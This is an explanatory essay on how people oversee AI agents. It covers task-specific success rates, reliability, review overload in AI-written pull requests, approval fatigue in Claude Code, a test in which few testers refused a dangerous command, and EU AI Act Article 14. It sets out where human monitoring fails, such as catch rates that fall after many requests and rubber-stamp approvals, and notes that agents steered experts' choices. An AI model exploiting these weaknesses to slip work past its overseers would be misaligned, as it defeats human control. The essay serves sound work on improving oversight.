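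The simulation does not show that one person can safely follow 40 aircraft, because the researchers did not vary the number to see where performance broke down. Every aircraft had a pilot on board, and the person on the ground was "another set of eyes". There were six diversions in 50 minutes, or about one every eight minutes, and that rate affects her workload more than the number of aircraft she follows. If a storm closed a major airport, a dozen aircraft could need her help at once.

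### Success rates that depend on the task

People who supervise AI agents face another difficulty, because the same agent can be good at one job and poor at another that looks similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without human intervention. Between 1 August and 18 October 2026, their estimated success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

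A researcher who delegates both tasks equally often will see agents succeed 52% of the time. If she relies on that average, she will trust them too little with training runs and twice as much as she should with serving code. In Lee and See's terms, her trust needs more specificity.

Success rates alone don't determine how much checking each task needs. Suppose a supervisor would need three hours to write a piece of serving code but can check whether an agent's version works in ten minutes. If she hands over 100 such tasks and 25 succeed, she spends about 17 hours checking and saves 75 hours of writing, not counting the time she spends on instructions. Delegating is worthwhile here even though the agent usually fails. Monitoring training runs may need more caution despite its higher success rate, because a run that the agent wrongly passes as healthy looks the same to her as a healthy one.

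People also need to update their trust as systems change. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A researcher who judged the agents in the spring and stopped delegating to them might have missed any later improvement, like an operator who stops using a controller she distrusts and never sees it get better. But OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the increase may not be due entirely to better agents.

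Two agents with the same success rate can need very different supervision. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separate reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and the severity of failures. They measure consistency of outcome by running each task several times, calculating its success rate p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. The result is 1 if every task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time.

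An agent that always succeeds at 79 out of 100 tasks and always fails at the other 21 scores 1 for consistency, while one that has a 79% chance of succeeding at each task scores 0.58², or about 0.34. A supervisor can learn which 79 tasks to give the first agent and then leave it alone for longer. She has to check everything the second agent does, because its success at a task yesterday is little help in predicting whether it will succeed at the same task today.

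Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose. They presented the work before this autumn's models came out, so it does not show how consistent those models are.

### Human attention as the limit

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied its own staff and reported that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many instead spent time on what the researchers call "meta-work", building tools to show what agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents.

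Accounts of the study differ on how long agents wait for people. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, writes that an agent spends 80% of an interactive session idle, waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, writes that waiting for people causes 80% of the delays in sessions. By that account, if delays took up a tenth of a session, agents would wait for people for only 8% of it. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reads the study as finding that agents spend more time waiting than working, which fits Dominguez's version better.

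If agents do wait most of the time, employees either have started many more than they can attend to or are busy with something else. Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex software, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not, since an idle agent can do much less harm than a person who rushes to approve its work to get it moving again.

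He also connects the study to an old idea in cognitive systems engineering, a field that grew up in the 1980s around the automation of dangerous processes. The idea is that new automation changes the work people do and seldom just reduces it. People responsible for half a week's worth of unread output have the new task of deciding which parts to read.

### Review load

Programmers normally propose a change to software as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months, by which time AI had written about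 90% of the pull requests.

Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, with the early-2025 level as 100 | 100 | 310 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
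| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Although the percentage of pull requests that people commented on fell, the number rose, to roughly 65 for every 39 before, because the total had tripled. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

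Reviewers who had twice as many pull requests, most of them larger than before, probably read each one less carefully than they used to. An approval without comment may still follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but weaker evidence that the lost reviews were unnecessary, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change, and some faults take years to show. Review also teaches people how their colleagues' code works. If they learn less about it, they may not notice the gap in their knowledge until an automated system fails and somebody has to repair it by hand.

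This was one company that had invested heavily in AI, and its developers chose when and how much to use it. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examines public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It finds that in the median project, the share of pull requests merged without any review was close to zero every month, for both agents and people. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), by contrast, cites research in which many pull requests from agents received no human review. Both findings can be true, because a median across projects gives a huge project with many unreviewed changes no more weight than a small one, and a review by software may count as a review.

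Reviewing AI-written code may take more work than reviewing human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also describes reviewers who mostly steer the agent towards a better version without inspecting the code independently. These reviewers are intervening in Sheridan's sense, but may have skipped most of the monitoring.

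### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required its user to approve each command or file change. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how user oversight changes with experience. According to the summary in jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

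Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes these users as stepping in when something seems unusual. On that reading, they have moved from approving every step to supervisory control, and their trust has become more specific as well as higher. This is plausible, but there are more ordinary explanations. Users who stop approving each command can no longer stop the agent by refusing and have to interrupt it instead, so part of the rise in interruptions may come from the change of method. People who dislike the agent are also unlikely to reach 750 sessions. Anthropic adds, in a passage that The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints, that manual approval was the default, so part of the shift away from it may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they get to know the agent.

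Users approve requests almost automatically. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, users rejected 39% of plans when the agent presented a whole plan. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted than a single command is, and there are far fewer plans to read.

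Even the 97% figure leaves out actions that users exempted from approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval requests.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, since nearly all the commands may have been fine. To judge how careful they were, one has to know which commands were bad.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them it was measuring whether they would refuse unsafe requests. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

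An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It caught 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only 6 that it had let through, so together they would have blocked 943. Anthropic has since made the classifier the default for most individual and team users, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer who was, and the company was testing its own product. The rate of one dangerous command caught in seven therefore may not apply to people in general. Still, more than 900 approvals that would look like human oversight in a log came from people who had missed an obvious danger or had not cared about it.

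Careful experts can also approve decisions that they barely made. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a statistical analysis in which some choices had more than one reasonable answer. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. With two equally good options, an analyst whom the agent did not influence would agree with it about half the time. Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, since the options were reasonable, but a record showing that an expert chose the method would be misleading about where the choice came from.

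### What would show that somebody judged the work

Pull request records also offer little insight into how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes, as *Plausible Is Not Enough* observes. Better evidence requires arranging the work so that judgements leave some trace.

A supervisor can measure how well reviewers notice faults by planting known errors, called **seeded errors**, in the agents' work and counting how many the reviewers catch. Suppose they catch 12 of 20 planted errors and also find 30 real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, reviewers catch about 60% of them, so there were about 50 real errors and about 20 remain. With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough, and the true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%.

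The planted errors also have to be realistic, because reviewers who catch a misspelt name may still miss a wrong assumption. People who know that a test is under way may look harder than usual. Somebody has to ensure that every planted error is removed before it can do harm. Planting errors also gives reviewers regular experience of failures, which can make them check more.

In a **sampled deep review**, a second person thoroughly examines a random sample of approved work to find what the first reviewer missed, preferably without knowing the first reviewer's verdict. If the second reviewer finds no serious faults in 60 items, the true rate is probably below 5%, based on a rule of thumb that divides 3 by the sample size. That could still mean up to 50 serious faults in 1,000 approvals. Lowering the limit to 1% would require about 300 items with no serious faults. It therefore makes sense to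 examine every change that could delete data or endanger somebody, and to sample the rest.

A supervisor also needs records of what the systems did to examine. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% had the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run available.

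A record of a reviewer's reasons shows what she considered. "Looks good" is nearly worthless as a record. A note such as "I ran it on a copy of the database, and it merged the records of two sisters who share a telephone" is more useful because it would be hard to write without doing the work, and a colleague can repeat the test. The reviewer might also record what would have led her to reject the change, or what she expected before she saw the agent's answer.

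Written reasons can be unreliable because people may not know what influenced them. In the trial with the 50 analysts, only 15% mentioned the AI when they explained their choices (Heil, 2026, *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*). A reviewer can also ask an agent to write her reasons for her. Written reasons are therefore most useful alongside planted errors or second reviews, which test the reviewer's judgement without relying on what she believes about it.

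All of this takes time from people who already have too much to review. A team that does not have that time could run fewer agents, or admit that nobody is reviewing some agents' work and limit what those agents can do.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of this oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Providers must design these so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

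- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these requirements. For stand-alone systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

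The list corresponds quite well to the monitoring and intervening stages of Sheridan's cycle. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article limits how many systems one person may oversee, though a person overseeing 40 systems may understand each one well and still not have enough time to monitor them.

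Requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias also demands little, because someone can know about the bias and still approve a dangerous command after 50 harmless ones. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could meet it on paper with a training slide and a stop button. To find out whether its overseers are effective, a provider would have to test them, for instance with planted errors.

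For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. If two people each caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, and worked independently, together they would catch about 25%. The figure could be lower if the second person knew that the first had already approved the match.
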